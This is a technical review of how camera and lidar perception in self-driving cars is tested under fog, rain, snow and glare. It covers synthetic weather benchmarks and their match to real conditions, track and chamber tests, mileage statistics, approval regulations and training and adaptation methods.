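| BEVDet | 35% | 26% | 14% | 10% |

BEVFormer's 10-point lead over DETR3D disappeared in artificial snow. BEVDet did worst, partly because it first estimates each pixel's distance and then uses these estimates to place objects on the map. Artificial snow and darkness caused the largest distance errors in another model that works the same way.

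Xie and colleagues left fog and snow out of their tests of models that combine cameras with lidar. Their filters alter only the camera image, but real fog and snow affect both sensors. Both teams also warn against training on the filters used in the test, because a network could then score well by learning the filters themselves.

### Weather calculated from distances

A more realistic method applies the fog equation to each pixel, based on the distance to the object shown there. In fog with 200 metres' visibility, an object 10 metres away would keep 86% of its contrast, while one 150 metres away would keep only 11%. A flat filter that halves contrast everywhere therefore removes too much from nearby objects and too little from distant ones.

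Foggy Cityscapes, made by Sakaridis and colleagues, uses the equation to add fog to real street pictures. Michaelis and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN kept 83% of its AP at about 600 metres' visibility, 69% at 300 metres and 51% at 150 metres. The simulated fog must also have the right brightness. Mohamed and Huang based their method for estimating this brightness on an analysis of more than 2,000 real foggy pictures.

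Rain and snow are harder to calculate, because drops and flakes move, vary in size and bend or block light individually. Some researchers instead adjust the artificial weather until it resembles real pictures. *CrowdCC* (2026), a test of software that counts people in crowds, measures two features of real rain pictures and two of real snow pictures. The same features of its artificial rain and snow must fall within the middle 80% of the real values at every strength. According to *CrowdCC*, this checks only appearance, not whether the models that do best in artificial weather also do best in real weather.

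### Generated weather and simulated streets

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns from examples what weather looks like. One network is trained to alter clear pictures so that a second network can't distinguish them from real pictures of rain or snow. The first network can add wet reflections or a white verge that nobody programmed, but it can also erase a distant cyclist or turn pavement into road. The labels from the clear picture are then wrong, and the perception network being tested may be marked wrong for a correct answer.

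A driving simulator avoids such errors because it builds the whole street. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, can supply the exact position of every object and the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) describes how to record a simulated drive in clear weather and replay the same traffic in fog, rain and darkness. But CARLA's images look artificial, and it has no built-in snow. The researchers therefore pass the images through a diffusion model, an image generator that can add realistic snow, and then through a GAN.

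A simulator can also test the whole driving system. If the software brakes late for a car in the fog, the next frame shows that car closer, whereas a filtered recording shows the same frames whatever the software does.

The newest method replaces the hand-built simulator with a world model, a network that generates what the sensors would record as the car moves. Waymo (2026) based its world model on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a large, varied set of videos, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. An engineer can change the weather with a written instruction. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a snowy street lined with palm trees and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded.

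Waymo's generated scenes include snow on the ground and deep water, which simple filters leave out, but its announcement gives no figures comparing the driving software's errors in generated and real weather. Generated lidar data need particular scrutiny because ordinary videos do not record how snowflakes scatter a laser pulse.

### Testing without a correct answer

For steering, the correct answer is often unclear, since several slightly different angles can all be safe. Metamorphic testing avoids the need for one by checking how the output changes when the input does. *DeepRoad* (2018) explains the idea with the sine function. A tester who does not have the correct value of sin(x) can still check that sin(−x) equals −sin(x), and a program that breaks this rule must contain an error. For a steering network, the rule is:

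steering(picture with added rain) ≈ steering(original picture)

The tester chooses how much the steering angle may change. If the limit is 3 degrees and added rain changes the angle from 2 degrees left to 9 degrees left, the network fails the test.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) used altered pictures to test three networks from a competition run by the online school Udacity. The team altered the pictures in nine ways, including adding fog or rain, blurring and rotating. They chose combinations of these changes by measuring neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that respond strongly to at least one test picture. Combining changes doubled this share on average compared with the original pictures. The team found thousands of steering errors, many of which could have led to fatal crashes.

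That total depends on how many pictures the program generates and how strict the limit is, so it is not a failure rate. The networks were early competition entries that steered directly from camera pictures, so the total is weak evidence about current cars.

*DeepRoad* used a GAN to generate weather, replacing the simple fog and rain filters of tools like *DeepTest*. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), its developers argued that such filters cannot simulate complex weather. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that the GAN produced better images but had to be trained first.

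More realistic pictures do not fix the weaknesses of the rule that steering should stay the same when the weather changes. A network passes if it steers towards the kerb both with and without the added weather, and it may fail for correctly changing course, for example if snow has narrowed the lane. If the fog is so thick that the road has disappeared, the safe response is to slow down, which a test of steering alone does not measure. Labelled scenes can reveal when a network makes the same steering error in both versions, and FogDrive provides such scenes at several fog densities.

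### Removing the fog or training on it

Panwar and colleagues built FogDrive from 666 simulated 20-second drives in six CARLA towns, half by day and half by night. Each of the 132,996 recorded moments appears in clear air and in the same three densities of fog.

This let the team compare two remedies for fog on the same pictures. The first uses software to remove the fog (dehazing), then passes the result to a detector trained on clear-weather pictures. The second trains the detector on foggy pictures. The table gives the average precision (AP) for vehicles at each visibility level. Without fog, the detector trained on clear-weather pictures scored 69%.

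| Method | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-trained detector, fog left in | 56% | 46% | 27% |
| Clear-trained detector, fog removed by DehazeFormer | 59% | 50% | 33% |
| Clear-trained detector, fog removed by DCP | 63% | 56% | 44% |
| Detector trained on fog | 69% | 72% | 65% |

At 50 metres, fog lowered the score of the detector trained on clear-weather images by 42 points. The best dehazing method recovered 17 of those points, and training on fog recovered nearly 38.

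The best method, DCP (dark channel prior), dates from 2009 and needs no training. Almost any small patch of a clear outdoor picture contains something dark in at least one colour, so if a patch has no dark values, DCP treats the extra light as fog and subtracts it. DehazeFormer, from 2023, is a neural network trained on pairs of hazy and clear pictures.

Panwar and colleagues also trained DehazeFormer further on FogDrive's own pairs. DehazeFormer's pictures then resembled the clear originals far more closely than DCP's did, with a mean squared error at least ten times smaller. Yet the detector found vehicles no better in them, so image quality was a poor basis for choosing between the two programs. DCP's pictures look unnatural, but they have strong contrast and sharp outlines, which apparently help the detector more than accurate colours do.

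A detector trained on fog at 100 metres' visibility scored higher than the clear-trained detector did in clear air. The team points out that FogDrive labels vehicles only up to 100 metres away, so the fog never completely hid a labelled vehicle, and that it also washed out distracting backgrounds. The difference is only 2 points, so chance variation in training could also explain it.

The comparison favours training on fog in one respect, because each fog-trained detector was tested at the density it was trained on, while the other detector was tested on dehazed images without having been trained on any. Training it on such images might narrow the gap. Real fog also varies in density along a road, so a detector cannot be chosen in advance to match it.

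FogDrive also has no pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. Half its scenes take place at night, but its fog equation assumes daylight and does not reproduce the glow that headlights and street lamps create in fog. Its results therefore apply best to detecting vehicles in daytime fog.

### Do artificial scores predict real ones?

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026) proposes two checks for simulated rain: it should physically resemble real rain, and it should make perception fail in the same pattern. Passing the first check does not guarantee passing the second. Xie and colleagues, for example, found that their filtered pictures had a similar spread of pixel values to real bad-weather pictures. But their tests also showed that this spread is a poor guide to harm, because motion blur barely changed it but lowered scores considerably.

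Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested the second check directly in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*. They scored each of several segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes twice, once on Cityscapes pictures with the 15 filters at medium strength and once on ACDC's pictures of real bad weather. The table gives the correlation between the two scores, where 1 means they rise together in a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

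| Filter | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15, averaged | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The snow filter was a good guide to which networks do well in real snow, but the fog filter was a poor guide to real fog, possibly because it does not account for distance. The frost filter, which overlays a semi-transparent picture of ice, predicted the fog scores better. The brightness filter was a weak guide to night scores, which is less surprising because it makes pictures lighter.

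The overall correlation of 0.76 does not justify the conclusion by Agnihotri and colleagues that testers need not photograph real conditions. It accounts for only 58% of the variation between networks in real weather, and part of the correlation may exist because better networks do better in all conditions. Correlation also doesn't measure the level of the scores. It could be perfect even if every network scored 30 points lower in real fog than in artificial fog.

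To compare levels, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *S2R-Bench*, recorded real snow, fog and strong light around Beijing and used published tools to add the same conditions to clear recordings from the same car. A camera-based detector trained on clear recordings had these AP scores for cars:

| Weather | Light snow | Moderate snow | Fog | Strong light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 25% | 9% | 8% | 22% |
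| 3D_Corruptions_AD | 22% | 15% | 30% | 16% |
| MultiCorrupt | 31% | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| RoboDepth | 23% | 16% | 31% | 31% |

All three tools came fairly close in light snow. In fog, they gave scores about three to four times the real one, so a developer relying on them would have badly overestimated the detector. (The table omits a fourth tool, Robo3D, which gave 39% in every condition and had probably left the camera pictures unchanged.)

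The real and artificial scenes differed, however, and the tools were not set to match the real fog's density. A detector using lidar scored 54% in real light snow but no more than 33% in any artificial version. Snow does not help lidar, so probably either the real snowy drives had easier traffic or the tools exaggerated the snow's effect. The experiment therefore shows that scores in real and artificial weather can differ widely, but not how much of the difference comes from unrealistic weather.

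An older result suggests that artificial tests can predict whether a method will help in real weather, but not how much. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector with additional repainted images, like those Geirhos had used to reduce reliance on texture. This raised the detector's AP on filtered Cityscapes images by 41% relative to its previous value. On real images from BDD100K, the same method raised AP by about 3% in snow and 5% at night. There was less to gain on the real images because the weather was often mild, and many of the "rainy" ones showed only wet roads.

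### Snow on the ground

The usual snow filters imitate falling flakes, but in SnowyLane, snow on the ground harmed lane detection far more than falling flakes did. A car could pass a test with artificial flakes and still fail to detect the lane on a snow-covered street. Wang and colleagues write that existing benchmarks also leave out snow-covered cars and sensors blocked by ice.

The high correlation for snow in Agnihotri's study does not remove this concern, because it is based on an average over all classes, including buildings, sky and vegetation, which a network can often recognise even when snow hides the kerb. A similar comparison for lane lines and kerbs alone would be more informative, but it would need artificial snow that covers the road. SnowyLane's simulated roads and Waymo's world model can both provide this.

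### Glare inside the lens

A brightness filter raises the values of all pixels together, whereas real glare affects some parts of the image much more than others. DETR3D kept 95% of its score under the brightness filter, but that is almost no evidence of how well it would perform in low sun.

*Simulating Refractive Distortions and Weather-Induced Artifacts for Resource-Constrained Autonomous Perception* (2025) credits Flare7K++, a collection of flare images, with making artificial lens flare much more realistic. But ACDC has no glare condition, so Agnihotri's comparison does not cover glare. In the Beijing recordings, two tools overstated the harm from strong light and one understated it. It is still unknown whether the networks that do best with artificial flare also do best in real low sun.

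### Drivers who ignore the fog

Tests that change only the weather leave the traffic as it was. In FogDrive, the other vehicles drive as they did in clear air, even when visibility is 50 metres. In real fog, drivers may slow down, bunch together behind a lorry's tail lights or stop on the hard shoulder. Objects then appear at distances and in places that are unfamiliar to the detector, which can cause errors that a test could miss even if its artificial fog were perfect.

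A simulator can make simulated drivers slow down in fog, but a developer has to decide how much they slow down and how many don't slow down at all. Recordings of traffic in real fog can supply those figures. A practical test would first add fog without changing the traffic, to measure the fog's effect on the camera image alone, and then repeat the drive with traffic that behaves as it did in the recordings.

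## How are whole vehicles tested and approved for bad weather?

Testing a detector on images measures only part of what keeps a car safe in bad weather. Safety also depends on the wipers, brakes, tyres and planning software. A car that detects a pedestrian in fog can still hit them if it brakes too late. Testers therefore run complete vehicles in fog chambers, on test tracks and on winter roads. Approval rules determine how much evidence from these tests a company must produce before it can sell a car or open a robotaxi service.

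### Fog and rain in a chamber

Natural fog is rarely present on the day of a test, and its density changes from minute to minute. Cerema, a French public agency for transport and planning, therefore produces full-scale fog and rain in a chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. Its staff control the intensity of the rain and the visibility and droplet size of the fog.

The standard measure of visibility is the meteorological optical range, which the World Meteorological Organization explains in WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*. It is the distance over which fog reduces a parallel beam of light to 5% of its original strength, the same threshold as in the fog formula. An instrument can calculate it by sending a beam along a path of known length L and measuring the share T that arrives:

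V = L·ln(0.05)/ln(T)

If 55% of the light gets through 10 metres of fog, the visibility is 50 metres. Fog droplets settle and evaporate, so the chamber has to keep replacing them to keep visibility at 50 metres.

Two fogs with the same visibility can produce different camera images. Small and large droplets scatter light in different directions, and at night a car's headlights brighten the fog in front of it, which the optical range does not account for. Cerema can make fog with small or medium droplets, so testers can check whether droplet size affects a sensor.

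A fog chamber's length limits which road conditions it can reproduce. In fog with 200 metres' visibility, a pedestrian 100 metres away keeps 22% of their contrast. A chamber 30 metres long can match that contrast at 25 metres by using fog with 50 metres' visibility. But the pedestrian then appears four times as tall in the image, which makes detection easier than on the road.

PRISSMA, a French research project, describes the chamber as a static enclosure. A car can't drive through it at motorway speed behind a lorry, so the test leaves out tyre spray. It also leaves out low sun and snow on the ground. Cerema scheduled a larger chamber, PAVIN Extreme Weather, to open in October 2024. Despite its name, Cerema describes it as a chamber for rain and fog, with stable temperatures and uniform lighting, both natural and artificial.

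### Emergency braking through a wet windscreen

In 2021 the American motoring association AAA tested driver assistance in simulated rain. Its engineers put a water tank and pump in the back of each car and mounted a nozzle above the windscreen to spray all the glass. According to AAA's *Rained Out*, cars with automatic emergency braking hit a stationary vehicle in 17% of runs at 25 mph (40 km/h) and in 33% of runs at 35 mph (56 km/h). Cars with lane keeping switched on left their lane in 69% of runs.

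MotorBiscuit's *AAA Says Rain Hampers Driving Assistance Tech* reports that in dry conditions the cars never hit the stationary vehicle, but lane keeping still failed 37% of the time. The water therefore explains the collisions but less than half of the lane departures.

No water reached the road or the tyres, so longer braking distances can't have caused the collisions. The likely cause is the camera's view through the wet glass. Real rain could do more harm, because it also makes the road slippery and hides distant objects. But a nozzle close to the windscreen may not produce the same drops as the moderate to heavy rain AAA wanted to imitate.

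The cars gave no warning that the spray had made their braking systems unreliable. AAA also stamped a mixture of insects, dirt and water onto the windscreens, but this made little difference. The test covered only four models, all now at least five years old, so its percentages do not describe current cars.

### Reflective clothing at night

Clothing can also make a pedestrian harder for a car to recognise. In *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety drove three 2023 models at 25 mph, with their headlights dipped, towards an adult dummy crossing a dark track. The researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the street lighting, up to the 20 lux that US authorities recommend for crossings. The table gives the average reduction in speed, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

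| Car and lighting | Black clothes | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, unlit | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, unlit | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester, unlit | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

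The strips ran along the dummy's limbs and joints, much like those on road workers' clothing. They help human drivers recognise a walking person, but the Honda and the Mazda did not slow down at all when the dummy wore them. Across all runs, the Honda hit the dummy 84% of the time and the Mazda 88%. The Subaru hit it once, at 10 lux with the strips, after slowing by more than 80%.

The institute does not know why the Honda and the Mazda failed. David Kidd, who ran the study, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors. A lack of light is a poor explanation, because the strips reflect more light back to the car than black cloth does. Using cameras does not alone explain the failures, since Subaru's system relies on a pair of them. More street lighting did not always help. The Honda slowed by 95% for the dummy in white at 10 lux but by only 62% at 20 lux.

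Night performance has improved in recent years. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that only four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating in the institute's new night test of pedestrian braking. The cars AAA tested avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. In 2025 AAA also tested high-visibility clothing, and its effects ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, so the problem was not limited to the institute's two cars.

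### How Waymo tests for winter

A robotaxi company has to test much more than braking. Waymo describes three kinds of winter testing. Its cars have driven in Upstate New York, on Michigan's Upper Peninsula and in the Sierra Nevada, where they encounter real snow and traffic but the company can't choose the weather. On closed courses, engineers can repeat a dangerous event, such as losing grip on ice, without putting the public at risk. In simulation, Waymo can also test events too rare to wait for, such as the heavy snow that fell on New Orleans in early 2025.

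Waymo validates the software, then sets guidelines for each city on the conditions in which its cars may operate. All of this comes from the company's own account, which covers the method but includes no pass marks, failure counts or figures comparing simulated with real drives in snow, so an outsider can't judge how well the cars did.

### How many miles without a failure are enough?

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a serious failure in every mile it drives in snow. The probability that it drives n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the failure rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of at least one failure in n miles would be more than 95%. So after n miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

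The last column of the table assumes that snow makes up 1% of a fleet's driving:

| Failure rate to rule out | Snow miles without a failure | Total fleet miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 3 million |
| 1 per 100,000 miles | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 1 per million miles | 3 million | 300 million |
| 1 per 100 million miles | 300 million | 30 billion |

The bottom row is roughly the rate of fatal crashes among human drivers in the United States. Waymo reports tens of thousands of miles in snow, which belong in the top row, and only if no serious failure occurred in them. If 1% of the company's 271 million driverless miles up to June had been in snow, those 2.7 million miles would come close to the third row. But Denver is the first of its service cities with much snow, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*.

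A car that only just meets the target of one failure per million miles will usually fail this test, because it has a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without a failure. A car with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance. A single failure raises the required distance from 3 million to about 4.7 million miles.

The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk. Three million miles driven in light snow at midday are little evidence of safety on ice at night, so a developer has to count the miles in each kind of winter condition separately or choose routes that include those conditions in realistic proportions. Strictly, the count restarts at zero after a software update, although replaying old recordings through the new version can show whether its decisions have changed. Simulated miles are inexpensive, but they count only to the extent that failures in simulated weather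 match those in real weather.

The same statistical limit applies to track tests. If a car completes n runs without a collision, the exact 95% upper bound on its collision rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 26% for ten runs. A few runs are therefore enough to identify a car that never brakes for reflective strips, but not to show that another car almost always does.

### Standards for hazards without a fault

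ISO 26262, the usual safety standard for car electronics, covers faults such as a broken wire. It does not cover the failure in AAA's test, because the camera had not broken down. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise while everything works as designed, such as a camera missing a pedestrian because of low sun.

Developers who follow ISO 21448 look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, estimate the risk, change the system and test it again. They sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They must remedy known hazards, such as glare at a tunnel exit, and search for unknown ones, for instance by driving in new places. Finally, they must argue in writing that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard does not prescribe a particular weather test, and developers choose the pass marks.

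ISO 34503, published in 2023, provides a common way to describe an operational design domain (ODD). It helps companies replace vague terms such as "light rain" with limits that can be reproduced in a test chamber, such as rainfall in millimetres per hour or visibility in fog in metres. The standard does not set these limits or require proof that the car can recognise them. It is voluntary unless a law or contract refers to it.

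### Approval in Europe

In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before anyone can sell it. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers Level 3 automated lane keeping on motorways. The manufacturer declares how far ahead the system detects other road users, and testers check the figure, which must be at least 46 metres for a system limited to 60 km/h. The manufacturer must also document how the system handles weather that shortens this distance, for example by slowing down or handing control back to the driver. The regulation does not prescribe a specific test in fog or snow.

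*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* applies to fully automated vehicles, including robotaxis that serve a defined area. It requires the vehicle to recognise rain, snow, fog, light levels and the state of the lane markings, and to detect when these fall outside its operational design domain (ODD). When the vehicle reaches the limit of its ODD, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and stop. The operating manual must state any weather restrictions, and the regulation gives "no snow" as an example.

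The car must also anticipate when it will leave its operational design domain (ODD). This is especially important in fog because the car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared when it has to stop. At that rate, it needs about 96 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so a car that reacts only once it is inside a dense fog bank will drive deep into it before stopping.

In Europe, the manufacturer sets a car's weather limits, and the authority then assesses whether the car is safe within those limits and stops when it reaches them. A manufacturer could exclude snow entirely and still obtain approval, so TNW is only half right in writing that the company does not decide the limits.

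The regulation's minimum set of driving scenarios consists of traffic situations, such as turning across oncoming cars or reacting to a vehicle that cuts in. Manufacturers must add other critical situations they can reasonably foresee, and the regulation mentions heavy rain and low sun that dazzles a camera. The authority may run its own test of any requirement. Weather tests are therefore possible, but this part of the regulation sets no rainfall, fog density or snow depth at which a car must pass.

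One of the traffic scenarios, in which another vehicle cuts in, assumes stronger braking than a car may manage on packed snow. For example, if the other vehicle is travelling 50 km/h slower than the automated car, the automated car must avoid a collision when it would otherwise take at least 1.41 seconds to reach that vehicle. The calculation assumes braking at 6 metres per second squared, yet the requirement applies "independently of environmental conditions". On packed snow, a car may manage only 3 metres per second squared, and the same calculation then gives 2.6 seconds. A manufacturer can exclude such roads from the ODD or use other figures if it documents and justifies them.

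The regulation also suggests a target for overall safety, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, though manufacturers may use another measure. By the rule of three, demonstrating this rate takes 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving 12 hours a day, would need about 21 months. Demonstrating the same rate in snow would take the fleet about 170 years if snow made up 1% of its hours.

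As with a network's average error, a car could meet this target overall and still be far more dangerous in snow. The regulation compares the risk with that of human driving in similar situations, so an authority could object, but only if the manufacturer's evidence covers snow separately.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left these weather clauses unchanged. It made large-scale approval of automated valet parking possible, but robotaxis approved under the small-series scheme are still limited to 1,500 vehicles per type per year.

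The UN has separate rules for driver assistance, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex. They restrict each system to defined operating limits, but the driver stays responsible for the car throughout, so the rules depend on the driver to notice if rain stops a system from sensing its surroundings.

### The UN's new rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, according to *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026). *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that cars must drive at least as safely as a competent human, and that manufacturers must support this with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads.

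The vote produced two texts. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that use type approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States, but it is binding in a country only after that country writes it into national law.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) called it a draft in its notice of 30 July and gave the participating countries six months to object. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

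According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely less on strict pass-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring of cars in service. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The law firm Sidley notes that manufacturers must also describe the ODD. The drafts therefore address weather mainly through the limits declared in the ODD and the argument made in the safety case.

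This approach makes sense because no fixed list of tests could cover every mixture of slush, darkness and roadworks. But two authorities may accept very different evidence for the same claim about snow. The forum has been preparing guidance to make their decisions more uniform, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists for the forum's November session. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, which represents motoring clubs as well as motor sport, calls the rules a beginning rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

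### Self-certification in the United States

US manufacturers do not need federal approval before they sell a vehicle. They certify their own vehicles as meeting the federal safety standards, including those for brakes, lights and crash protection. NHTSA can later test vehicles, investigate defects and order recalls. The standards include no test of automated driving in snow or fog, so a company can put a compliant vehicle on the road without showing NHTSA how its software performs in those conditions. A weakness may be discovered only through incidents, as happened before Waymo's recalls.

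California requires companies applying to run driverless cars to name the conditions, such as snow or fog, in which the cars cannot operate reliably. The state can restrict or suspend a company's permit, but it does not set a standard weather test.

In October 2026, NHTSA sent the UN's working group a list of possible chapters on automated driving. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), the list covers roadworks, safety cases and validation methods, but has no chapter devoted to weather.

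Under type approval, an authority can reject a weak safety argument before launch, which it cannot do under self-certification. But a European authority cannot observe 3 million failure-free miles in snow before launch either, so both systems depend on what companies report once the cars are in use. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to send the authority data on safety in service, while NHTSA's standing order requires companies to report crashes. Regulators cannot calculate a failure rate for snow from these crash reports without knowing how many miles the cars drove in it.

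## Do better training and extra sensors close the gap?

The right fix for a perception failure in bad weather depends on its cause. Better training can help a network recognise what the camera recorded, but information the camera did not record has to come from another signal, such as a lidar or radar echo. If something is blocking the lens, cleaning the lens may be enough.

### Adding bad weather to the training data

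The most direct remedy is to record and label pictures of bad weather for training. This raised HRNet's mIoU on ACDC from 35% to 75%, and training on ACDC and Cityscapes together did not lower its score on Cityscapes' clear-weather pictures. The main drawback is the labelling time, about 5,300 hours for the 1,600 training pictures at 3.3 hours each.

Synthetic weather is cheaper, because the clear picture already has labels and the developer chooses the severity. Panwar and colleagues tested which severities to choose. They trained TransFusion-L, which detects vehicles in lidar data, on light fog, on dense fog, or on a mixture of three densities with only slightly more scenes in total. The table gives the AP:

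| Fog in training | Light fog | Moderate fog | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 91% | 89% | 76% |
| Dense | 90% | 85% | 76% |
| Mixed | 93% | 87% | 78% |

A model trained only on dense fog scored 2 points lower in light fog and 4 points lower in moderate fog than one trained only on light fog. Training on mixed scenes worked best overall. Using two and a half times as many mixed scenes raised the score in moderate fog but lowered it in dense fog. The team explains that more training could not help in dense fog because the simulated lidar recorded almost nothing beyond 36 metres there.

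### Learning from pictures without labels

A fleet of cars can record far more bad weather than people can label. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses these unlabelled pictures together with labelled pictures from clear weather. Most current methods rely on self-training, which Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, also use:

1. A network called the student trains on the labelled clear pictures.
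2. A second copy, the teacher, follows it slowly. After each step, the teacher's new weights are 99.9% of its old ones plus 0.1% of the student's.
3. The teacher labels the bad-weather pictures. Its guesses are called pseudo-labels.
4. The student also trains on the pseudo-labels, using altered versions of the pictures, for example with objects pasted in from clear ones. If the teacher was confident about only 70% of a picture's pixels, that picture's pseudo-labels count for 0.7 instead of 1.

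The slow average smooths out the student's short-lived errors. The student also has to match the teacher's prediction while using a harder image, so it cannot depend on a single clue.

DAFormer (2022) combined self-training with a stronger network and sampled rare classes more often during training. HRDA added high-resolution detail. MIC hides parts of each picture so that the student network must label them from their surroundings. Li's method, ICM, targets surfaces without a fixed shape, such as road, pavement and sky. It divides a picture into 64 patches and finds those where the teacher network gives its two most likely classes nearly equal probabilities. It then replaces pixels in those patches with pixels of the same class from patches where the teacher was more confident.

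The table gives scores on ACDC's test pictures, from Li's comparison:

| Method | Road | Pavement | People | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAFormer (2022) | 58% | 51% | 58% | 55% |
| HRDA (2022) | 88% | 58% | 69% | 68% |
| MIC (2023) | 91% | 67% | 71% | 70% |
| WA2Net (2025) | 95% | 77% | 73% | 74% |
| ICM (September 2026) | 90% | 84% | 77% | 76% |

ICM has the highest average of the adaptation methods compared, slightly above the 75% that HRNet reached in 2021 when trained with labels. A newer network trained with labels might still do better. Most of ICM's lead over MIC comes from its newer pretrained model, DINOv3. Swapping pixels added only 1.3 to 2 points.

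The average does not show that ICM scored lower than WA2Net on both road and sky. For sky, ICM scored 77%, compared with 96% for WA2Net. Li and colleagues suspect that their method is less effective on very dark nights, when even the sky and the trees are hard to tell apart.

Self-training can reinforce a common mistake because the student learns to repeat the teacher's errors. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists results for DeepLabv2 that show this. Without adaptation, the network scored 38% overall and 72% on road. A method called VBLC raised the overall score, which is the usual measure, to 48% but lowered the road score to 50%.

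The team's own method, HeuSCM, learns which classes to emphasise at each stage of training. It raised DeepLabv2 to 59%, more than the 55% the network reached with ACDC's labels in 2021. But the size of this gain is uncertain. HeuSCM builds on an earlier method, Refign, and beat it by almost 11 points on the test pictures but only 0.3 points on the 406 validation pictures, which developers use to choose settings. *Bridging the Generalization Gap in Adverse Weather Segmentation* (2026) describes such gaps between validation and test scores as the field's central problem.

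Neither Li's nor Wang's comparison includes clear-weather scores after adaptation. Both methods keep training on the labelled clear pictures, which should limit any loss.

### Adapting while the car drives

Developers normally finish self-training before they release the software, whereas test-time adaptation changes the network while it is in use. A simple version, used by Schneider and colleagues, recalculates the averages in batch normalisation.

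TENT (2021) also adjusts the scale and offset that the network applies after normalisation. It has no labels, so it tries to make the network's predictions more certain by lowering their entropy:

H = −Σ p·ln(p)

Here p is the probability of each class. A pixel with a 60% probability of being road and 40% of being pavement has an entropy of 0.67, which falls to 0.33 if the probabilities are 90% and 10%.

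Lowering entropy is risky because a wrong answer can also have low entropy. If the pixel in this example is really pavement, the update makes the network more confident that it is road, and the next update starts from there. These errors can accumulate over a long drive in snow. In the extreme case, the network gives every pixel the same class, which produces very low entropy but a useless result.

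CoTTA (2022) was designed to limit this drift. It uses a slowly changing teacher and averages the teacher's predictions over several altered versions of each picture. After every update, it also resets a small random share of the weights to their original values. With a share of 1%, about 63% of the weights would be reset at least once in 100 updates. These resets keep the network close to its tested state but also limit how far it can adapt.

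How much adaptation worsens a network's performance in clear weather depends on the route. A network that has adapted to an hour of snow may do worse when the car enters a dry, lit tunnel. Adaptation also makes approval harder, because the network in the car is no longer exactly the one the developer tested.

### Large pretrained models with small additions

A large model pretrained on varied pictures may not need training on street scenes in bad weather. *FisherTune* (2025) reports a test that froze such a model's weights and trained only the part that turns its features into labels, using clear-weather images from Cityscapes. The model scored 67.5% on ACDC, almost twice the score of HRNet trained on the same images.

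Rein, a method from Wei, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Stronger, Fewer, & Superior*, adds small trainable modules between the frozen layers. The pretrained model has about 304 million weights and the modules have 3 million. Each module holds a set of learned vectors, called tokens. For every patch of the picture, it measures how similar the patch's features are to each token, then uses the most similar tokens to calculate a correction:

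new features = old features + correction

One token contributes nothing to the correction, so the module can leave a patch's features largely alone when they are already good.

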